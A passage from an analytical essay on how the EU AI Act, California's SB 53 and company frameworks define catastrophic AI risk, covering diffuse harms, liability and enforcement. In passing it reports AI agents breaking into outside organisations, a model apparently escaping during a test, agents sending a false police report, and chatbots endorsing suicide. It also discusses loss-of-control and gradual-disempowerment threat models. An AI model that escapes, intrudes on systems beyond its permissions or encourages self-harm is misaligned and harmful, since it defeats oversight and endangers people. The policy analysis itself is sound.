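The Code thus makes acceptable systemic risk a necessary condition for release, unlike the three American statutes. However, it doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria and decides whether it has met them. *The European Union's AI Act*, a scholarly critique, argues that the Act as a whole delegates critical regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight. The Code does provide some oversight, since signatories must give their unredacted framework and a detailed justification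 for each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

### Whether the definition narrows to four risks

The Code's drafters argued for months about the list. Their second draft separated risks that companies had to assess from "additional risks for consideration". The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the optional one, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional*, and left only the four risks above compulsory.

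The politicians who had negotiated the Act objected to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) said that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention" of their agreement. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), civil society groups made the same complaint about child sexual abuse material and intimate images. DutchNews' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025) cited a report in the newspaper Volkskrant that the companies behind systems such as ChatGPT would no longer have to test them for discriminatory or racist content.

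The drafters seem to have reasoned that threats to human rights do not mainly come from high-impact capabilities. Recital 110 gives them some support, since it says that systemic risks should be understood to grow with a model's capabilities and its reach. Discrimination grows with reach, because a biased model does more harm if more employers use it, but a more capable model may well be less biased.

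CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this a narrow interpretation and noted that the definition expressly includes fundamental rights. This objection is good but not decisive, because some threats to rights, such as automated manipulation of voters, do grow with capability. A stronger objection is that the drafters applied their reading inconsistently. People spread propaganda and hacked computers long before advanced AI, yet the drafters kept manipulation and cyberattacks on the compulsory list because better models make them worse. If making an old harm much worse is enough, a model that lets thousands of employers automate a biased decision could qualify too.

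The final version was a compromise. Signatories must consider discrimination, which the third draft would have let them ignore, but they can still conclude that the risk isn't systemic. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

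The chairs who drafted the safety chapter still favoured a narrow scope. In a statement published with the Code, they asked the Commission to say that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the chairs feared that hundreds of models would soon exceed the Act's threshold. Their concern about the number of models is reasonable, but the Commission could address it by raising the threshold, without excluding any kind of harm.

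There are signs that the wide definition is narrowing in practice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code, but METR wrote it for a developer that wants to address "potential catastrophic risks". Virkkunen said that the AI Office's requests for information covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models. The Commission's page on its *AI Scientific Panel*, a group of 60 independent experts, records a special meeting in October 2026 on loss of control, model monitoring and self-improving AI.

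However, when the European Commission announced the start of enforcement, it named "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four specified risks. The announcement was only a press release, but it makes it harder for a company to argue that the AI Office considers such threats irrelevant. The office's early focus on security also has an obvious explanation, which is that AI agents had just broken into several organisations. The best evidence would be the companies' own lists of systemic risks, but they send these to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders can't tell whether any company has listed discrimination.

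### Signatories and enforcement

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the Code for "overreach", and that no Chinese company was on the initial list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that they comply.

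The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce a risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the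 Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic over a model that had broken into three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

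In California, the Hugging Face breach probably didn't have to be reported because nobody was hurt. In Europe, the difficulty is that the Act exempts research, which some lawyers argue covers a model that escapes during a test. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports this view a little, because its signatories promise to assess risks throughout development and may have to review their whole framework after a near miss. But the Code is voluntary, and it can't extend the Act to activities that lawmakers exempted.

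### A hiring model that discriminates

Suppose a company releases an advanced model that stays under human control and can't help anyone make a weapon, break into a network or manipulate voters. Employers use it to rank job applicants, and it places people with foreign-sounding names below others who are equally qualified. If 2,000 employers each use it to screen 500 applicants a year, it ranks a million people annually.

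The ban on certain practices probably doesn't apply, because this model reads names. It would apply if the software inferred applicants' race from biometric data, such as their faces in video interviews. If a chatbot conducts the interviews, the transparency rules require disclosing that it is AI, but not that it is biased.

The model also passes the assessment for all four specified risks. If its developer signed the Code, the developer must then consider discrimination. It could decide that the risk isn't systemic, because a weak model can be just as biased, and release the model. Or it could decide that the risk is systemic, because only a model this capable could make a million automated judgements a year. In that case, it must set a criterion for acceptable discrimination and hold the model back until it meets the criterion. The second decision would be well founded, because the Code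 lists "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of systemic risk, but the Code doesn't require it. The AI Office could challenge the first decision, though it has not publicly done so in a similar case.

If the developer takes the narrow view and the AI Office does not intervene, avoiding the four risks is sufficient in practice for release. It is not sufficient under the Act as a whole, because hiring is a high-risk use, and from 2 December 2027 the rules for such uses will require risk management, checks of training data for bias, and human oversight. Those duties fall mainly on whoever supplies or uses the hiring software, so even after that date a developer could sell the underlying model for other purposes.

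Until that date, a rejected applicant has to rely on older anti-discrimination laws. After that, much will depend on national authorities. As of March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, according to 高.

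## Harms that the catastrophe definitions leave out

However many people the biased hiring model treats unfairly, it poses no catastrophic risk under California's law, because it injures nobody. Other harms fall outside the definitions for other reasons. Five requirements do most of the excluding:

- The harm must come from a single incident (California, New York and Illinois).
- It must consist of death, serious injury or financial loss (the three states and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*).
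- It must be new (OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*).
- It must not come from the lawful activity of the federal government (the three states).
- People must feel it at once or have no way to remedy it (OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*).

Many harms fail more than one of these requirements, so removing a single requirement would often let in less than its critics expect.

### Harm spread over many small events

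A harm is diffuse if each instance is small but the total is large. Conversations between chatbots and people in distress are the best-documented source of possible diffuse harm.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). The shares amount to about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week respectively, with some people in more than one group.

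These figures count people in distress but don't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been just as distressed without it, and some may have found help through it. OpenAI also warns that such rare conversations are hard to count. Suppose 150 in every 100,000 users are planning suicide, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of them and 99% of everyone else. It would flag about 149 of the 150, along with about 999 other people, so nearly nine in ten flags would be false. Any estimate has to correct for such errors, and a small mistake in the correction could change the total by hundreds of thousands of people.

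The harm depends mostly on how the chatbot responds. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated graders found that its new model behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that its models were likely to handle badly, so the 9% failure rate doesn't apply to all 1.2 million people. But even a failure rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,200 people a week received a poor response while planning suicide. What counts as a poor response is also partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who rated the answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

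Families of users who died by suicide have sued OpenAI. Under California's definition, each death would be a separate incident with one victim, so the deaths would not reach the threshold however many there were. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* would probably leave them out too, for the same reasons as the deaths from a medical chatbot's bad advice.

### Comparing expected deaths

A single-incident rule can leave out more expected deaths than it covers, as two invented cases show. In the first, a billion people use a chatbot that raises each person's risk of dying in a given year by one in a million, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. In the second, an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people, which amounts to 100 expected deaths a year.

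| | Chatbot | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths in a year | 1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 | 1% × 10,000 = 100 |
| Expected deaths in ten years | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies in ten years | Practically zero | About 90% |
| More than 50 deaths in a single incident | Never | Whenever the disaster happens |
| Catastrophic risk in California | No | Yes, if the model's conduct is on the state's list |

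The chatbot causes ten times as many expected deaths as the disaster, but only the disaster counts under the rule. A defender can reply that expected deaths are a poor measure of how bad a risk is.

The figure of 10,000 is a guess, and the worst disasters could kill far more people. If one in every 100 such disasters killed ten million people, the expected toll would rise from 100 to about 1,100 a year, which is more than the chatbot's. Nobody can estimate the chance of such an extreme case from past events. Expected deaths also don't reflect whether a harm can be reversed. The chatbot's developer can fix or withdraw it, but nobody can undo an epidemic, and human extinction would also prevent every future life.

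It is also uncertain whether the chatbot caused the deaths. If 90,000 of the billion users would have died by suicide anyway, another 1,000 deaths would raise the total by about 1%, which ordinary variation from year to year could easily hide. The chatbot might also save lives, perhaps more than 1,000. This uncertainty is a reason for caution about attributing 1,000 deaths to the chatbot, but it also means that a real harm of this size could go unnoticed for years, unlike a disaster that killed 10,000 people.

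These are good reasons to give rare disasters extra weight, but not to ignore the deaths involving the chatbot, as a company would if it tested its models only against California's definition.

### Harm to privacy and dignity

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter photographs. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Many users then asked Grok to remove the clothing from photographs of women and children, and it posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

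The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classified 12,995 of a sample of 20,000 Grok images (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, Grok would have generated about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that an estimated 23,000 of these were of children.

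The 3 million total probably overstates the worst of the harm. CCDH used an AI tool to sort the sample and counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. CCDH also didn't look at users' requests, so it couldn't tell altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones. But even if only a tenth of the images showed real people who had not consented, that would still be 300,000 images in 11 days.

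The images humiliated people and violated their privacy, but they didn't cause the kind of injury or property loss that California's definition covers. They would fall outside it even if they all counted as a single incident because one feature of one product produced them. OpenAI's definition of severe harm would exclude them for much the same reason.

Leaving out harms that a company can remedy is also a problem, because the remedy may come too late. In this case, xAI could have switched the feature off at any time, and the harm was plain to everyone. The company limited image editing to paying users on 9 January, but X did not restrict Grok's ability to undress real people until five days later. By then, other users could have copied and shared the pictures, and no change to Grok would remove those copies.

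As with the biased hiring model, a developer in the EU could argue that the risk isn't systemic because much weaker models can cause the same harm. That argument wouldn't work against the new ban on AI that makes such images without consent.

### Harm to political life

It is less clear how much harm AI persuasion does to politics. Two large experiments from 2026 seem to point in opposite directions.

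In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change volunteers' views on British policy questions in typed conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The volunteers did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. The debaters shifted volunteers' agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more.

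The AI models seem to have won because they wrote more, averaging 294 words per message compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and volunteers were poor at recognising false claims. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots also persuade better than standard campaign advertisements.

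Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied whether a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This shifted support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, and the margin of error included zero. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points.

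The secret instructions had few chances to work. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the participants using this version. The researchers then added an economics story to the app's daily news and suggested economic topics for conversation, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention.

These results are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well AI persuades once a persuasive conversation has begun, and Velez and colleagues found that a chatbot can rarely begin one without arousing suspicion. But the gap between 1 point and 21 points probably overstates the lasting difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. In their side experiment on attitudes to social media, the effect shrank by about 40% in three weeks. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their volunteers again five to ten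 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21-point effect faded in the same proportions, it would be about 13 points after three weeks and three points after several months.

A model's score on a persuasion test is therefore a poor measure of the political harm it will do, which also depends on who starts the conversations and how often. This supports OpenAI's argument that monitoring after release matters more than testing before it, at least for chatbots that people use for purposes other than politics. That argument is less reassuring about political campaigns, which can use AI to start millions of conversations by text message. If AI did decide an election, California's definition would exclude the harm, however strong the evidence, because it would involve no injuries or destruction of property.

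### Old harms made cheaper

Fraud is much older than AI, so it meets OpenAI's "net new" criterion only if a large enough fall in its cost counts as making it new. Such a fall could make unprofitable frauds profitable. In a hypothetical example, a confidence trick brings in an average of $2 per conversation. A gang that pays someone $5 to hold each conversation loses money. If a model can do it for five cents, the gang makes a profit of $1.95 million from a million conversations.

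Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well AI can persuade people to give money to charity. After a short conversation, volunteers could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. People may be more careful with their savings than with a £1 bonus. The effect had also disappeared when the researchers offered volunteers another bonus months later, but a scammer may need only one payment. Hackenburg and colleagues say a shortage of human workers has limited some activities until now, including scams.

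California's list of conduct includes theft by false pretence. But scams that a gang directed a model to carry out would probably fall outside the definition, like the gang hacking of hospitals. So would scams in which a model, entirely on its own, took $200 from each of ten million people in separate conversations. The losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the $1 billion threshold.

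### Surveillance and the concentration of power

California's exclusion covers only lawful activity by the federal government, not unlawful activity or activity by state or foreign governments. The exclusion probably matters little for surveillance, which rarely kills people or destroys property and so falls outside the definition anyway.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites two cases of democratic governments spying on their critics. Greece had a phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians, and Poland used Pegasus spyware against civil society. Pegasus is phone-hacking software, not a frontier model, and a court might find both operations unlawful. But the cases show that elected governments sometimes misuse such tools. AI could make this much easier, because somebody has to read the messages that spyware collects, and a model could read all of them. People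 who think the government is watching may also censor themselves, so surveillance can weaken an opposition without any arrests.

The word "lawful" offers little protection against the concentration of power, because a government that controls the legislature can make its own surveillance lawful. The European code of practice mentions the concentration of power, but the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where some of the most serious cases would arise.

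### Catastrophes that build up slowly

thezvi criticises OpenAI for leaving out slow harms, but concedes that there is less need to prepare for those that people can deal with later. However, a slow harm may become irremediable before people agree that it is serious. OpenAI's criterion can cover such a harm because it requires a harm to be instantaneous *or* irremediable, whereas the single-incident rule in the state laws excludes it.

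Companies mostly test for dangers that develop quickly. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) includes gradual loss of control alongside the sudden kind that companies typically assess, because people increasingly regard the gradual kind as a credible catastrophic threat.

Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture of an AI catastrophe "decisive", meaning that a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a destructive goal, kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. She contrasts this with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. Her main example takes place in 2040:

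1. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.
2. An AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents.
3. Financial markets, which were already unstable, crash, and riots follow.
4. Distrust makes it hard to restore order, while errors in AI systems spread through hospitals and communication networks.
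5. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the damage may become irreversible.

The cyberattack is so destructive because society was already fragile. In an invented example, a shock this large has a 5% chance of happening each year and, if it happens, a 0.1% chance of destroying a healthy society, so the yearly risk of collapse is one in 20,000. If years of smaller harms raise the 0.1% to 2%, the yearly risk becomes one in 1,000, even though shocks are no more common. The example shows why Kasirzadeh thinks social harms and existential risks should be considered together. California's definition might cover the cyberattack, but it would miss the earlier harms that made the attack so destructive.

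Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity survived and recovered when earlier civilisations collapsed. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the world also recovered from the pandemic, so it is weak evidence for an irreversible collapse. Another objection is that the accumulative model is too complex to predict anything. She answers that the complexity makes it more realistic and that regulators could monitor for warning signs. But a realistic model may still be impossible to test, and she leaves identifying the critical thresholds to later research.

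### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that might not involve an attack or a sudden collapse. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems useful partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
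3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one system make the others worse. For example, a company can use its wealth to change policy in ways that make it wealthier.
6. People eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

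Most of the argument rests on the claim that these systems serve people's interests because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output, so businesses need people to make things and to buy them. Similarly, a state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them reasonably content, and it would lose much of that reason if its taxes came from AI companies instead. A company that insisted on close human oversight might also lose business to faster competitors, so even managers who disliked the trend would have to follow it.

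Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy but control a shrinking share of the economy. This would be hard to recognise, because output and living standards could be rising. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

People may be able to keep power without working for longer than the argument implies. Pensioners still vote, and Norway's government still answers to its citizens even though it earns a great deal from oil. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs people for nearly everything else, including its police and army, and that AI might end this dependence too. They note that the share of American income going to workers has been stable for over a century. A large and lasting fall in that share would be evidence that the process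 had begun.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that increases the danger, and that they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People who expected to lose their livelihoods would probably organise, and their resistance might slow the trend, reverse it or lead to serious conflict.

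This criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it. In their view, companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. But neither paper estimates how strong the resistance would be, and Jedlička is right that much depends on it. But he also thinks that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause major upheaval.

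Nobody has shown that gradual disempowerment is likely, but it would be one of the worst catastrophes in history if it happened. It could happen without any incident that California's definition covers, because every model might stay under its owner's control and do nothing criminal. A developer could therefore contribute to it while avoiding every catastrophic risk that California recognises. Gradual disempowerment fits OpenAI's criteria better, because permanent disempowerment would be severe, new and irremediable, though it would be very hard to measure. It fits Anthropic's definition best, because that definition has no death toll and mentions destabilised global systems.

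### The cases under three definitions

The table shows how three definitions apply to these cases and, for comparison, to an engineered epidemic. Many of the European entries say "possibly" because a risk must be specific to advanced capabilities to qualify, and it is unclear how strictly the AI Office will apply this condition.

| Case | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
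|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered epidemic, made with a model's expert help, kills 10,000 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot contributes to thousands of separate suicides | Probably not, because the harm is old and OpenAI could correct the model | No, because each death is a separate incident | Possibly, as harm to public health |
| A chatbot makes sexualised images of real people | No, because nobody dies and the economic damage is too small | No, because there is no serious injury or large property loss | Possibly, as harm to fundamental rights |
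| AI manipulates voters on a large scale | No, because OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 | No, because there is no injury or property loss | Yes, and companies that signed the code must assess it |
| Criminals use AI to run millions of small frauds | Possibly, if lower cost makes the harm "new" and losses are large enough | No, because people direct the model and each fraud is small | Possibly, if the effect on the EU market is significant |
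| A government uses AI for lawful surveillance of its critics | No, because the harm is not death, injury or economic damage | No, for the same reason, even without the exclusion for federal activity | Possibly, but not if the use is exclusively for national security |
| Smaller harms weaken society until a cyberattack causes its collapse | The cyberattack counts, but the earlier harms probably don't | Only the cyberattack, and only if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Yes for the cyberattack, and possibly for the earlier harms |
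| People gradually lose control of the economy and the state | Possibly, but it would be hard to measure | No, because there is no single incident | Possibly, as harm to society as a whole |

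## How the definitions affect liability and enforcement

If a man kills himself after months of conversations with a chatbot, his one death is far fewer than the 50 casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. His family can still sue under tort law, the mostly judge-made rules on compensation for injuries, which set no minimum number of victims. A developer could therefore comply fully with SB 53 and still lose the lawsuit.

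### What compliance proves in court

In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Breaking a safety statute can establish the lack of care, but obeying it does not ordinarily prove that the defendant was careful, because legislators set minimum standards and can't foresee every danger.

Section 4 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential 1998 summary of American law, takes the same approach to products. A product that violates a safety statute is defective. If a product complies, the jury may consider that as evidence but can still find a defect. Both rules apply only to "the risks sought to be reduced" by the statute.

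The English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874) illustrates that limit. The law required ships to carry animals in pens so that disease would not spread. A shipowner provided no pens, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the claim failed because Parliament had been trying to prevent disease, not drowning. Similarly, because SB 53 concerns dangers other than suicide, neither the family nor the developer would gain much by showing whether the developer had complied with it.

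Following industry custom is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm off the American east coast. Their crews had missed the weather warnings because the tugs had no working radio receivers, which few tug owners supplied at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Most frontier frameworks focus on catastrophic risks, but a court could similarly decide that the whole industry should have done more for suicidal users.

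In tort law, obeying a safety statute is usually necessary for due care but not sufficient. It is not always necessary because courts excuse some violations, and in California a violation creates only a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut.

### A developer that did everything SB 53 requires

Suppose a company publishes a framework, follows it, tests its new chatbot for dangerous capabilities and files every report on time. A depressed man talks to the chatbot every night for months. It begins to agree with him that his life is not worth living. He kills himself, and his parents sue the company.

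The company can't argue that SB 53 replaced its ordinary duties, because the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) preserves "rights or remedies under existing law". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the catastrophic risk standard as a duty of care that courts can evaluate, but that duty would concern catastrophes, so the parents need a different one that covers what happened to their son.

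The parents would probably claim that the company was negligent, that it failed to warn users, and that the chatbot's design was defective. A California jury can decide a design claim by weighing the design's risks against its benefits and considering whether a safer alternative was feasible. The parents might propose a version that would have ended such conversations or referred their son to a crisis line. The company's weapons tests would be irrelevant. Its mental health tests could help the company by showing that it took care, or help the parents by showing that it knew how often the chatbot failed.

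The company's best defences have little to do with compliance. It could argue that a chatbot isn't a product, that the First Amendment protects its output as speech, or that the man's illness caused his death. Causation may be the hardest thing for the parents to prove, because many people in his condition would have been in danger without a chatbot. But the company can't escape liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously, because AB 316, a California law passed in 2025, bars developers from using that defence.

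The parents would have a stronger case if the company had broken SB 243, the state's law on companion chatbots. The law requires a procedure for dealing with suicidal content, so it addresses the danger that killed their son. It also lets injured people sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But the parents would first have to persuade the court that a general-purpose chatbot counted as a companion chatbot.

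### The lawsuits over chatbots

American courts have begun to consider such cases but have settled few of the legal questions. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had supplied computing infrastructure.

In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed much of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to go ahead. Courts do not generally treat words and ideas as products, but the judge held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from alleged design defects, such as failing to check users' ages and giving characters human mannerisms. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted the harm.

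These rulings are encouraging for plaintiffs but don't settle much, because the judge was deciding only whether the claims could proceed and so assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. Her distinction between design and content is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because its design produces the content. If a chatbot tells a teenager that he would be better off dead, a lawyer can describe this as a harmful idea, which is content, or as a failed safeguard, which is design.

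No higher court will review that distinction in this case if the settlement holds. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed in principle to settle suits by other families (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

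OpenAI has been the main defendant since then. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine claimed that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his suicide. They sued for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition. OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

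Many more suits followed, and in February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases under one judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a local report from 1 December, counts 33 coordinated lawsuits.

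The court can look for a pattern across separate injuries, which is not possible under SB 53's single-incident rule. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) names the proceeding "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but that title does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The Florida ruling does not bind the California judge either.

One of the newer plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died in Lebanon. Habib blames the death on philosophical conversations in which ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026). Causation will be hard to prove, because a jury would have to separate the effect of those conversations from everything else in a teenager's life. Tech Justice Law (2026), which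 represents plaintiffs against OpenAI, filed Habib's suit with two others in October. The San Francisco cases were still unresolved at the beginning of December.

When a user kills someone else, a court may also have to decide what duty the developer had. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If the court accepts this, developers will face less risk from lawsuits over users' violence, and the same argument could protect them when a terrorist uses a model.

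### Public enforcement without a catastrophe

Governments can also act against developers under consumer protection law. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own courts, and Florida had brought a similar case in June. As Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about its products, especially to parents. Their examples of harm include encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

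These cases depend partly on what "safe" means to the public. SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with a framework, so a company that truthfully reported a low risk of catastrophe would not violate it. Under consumer law, whether a claim is misleading generally depends on the impression it gives an ordinary customer. A parent who reads that a chatbot is safe probably expects more than that it won't help anyone build a weapon. A company that tests mainly for catastrophic risk therefore takes a legal risk if it advertises the results as proof of safety in general.

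The attorneys general also cite the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa has added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The breach, which OpenAI arguably didn't have to report under SB 53, has become evidence in other states. The suits are only accusations so far. The same lawyers wrote large parts of all eight, so the number of suits is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it may seem.

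The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had sought documents from Anthropic and OpenAI on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC has not publicly accused either Anthropic or OpenAI of breaking the law.

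The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC wrote that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, which is nearly the reverse of California's single-incident rule. Under the same statement, emotional distress alone is ordinarily not enough, so the FTC would have a harder case against a chatbot that merely upset people than against one that gave dangerous advice or took their money.

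Four non-profits are trying a private version of this approach. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The court can hear the case whether or not anyone has died. The complaint describes AI agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

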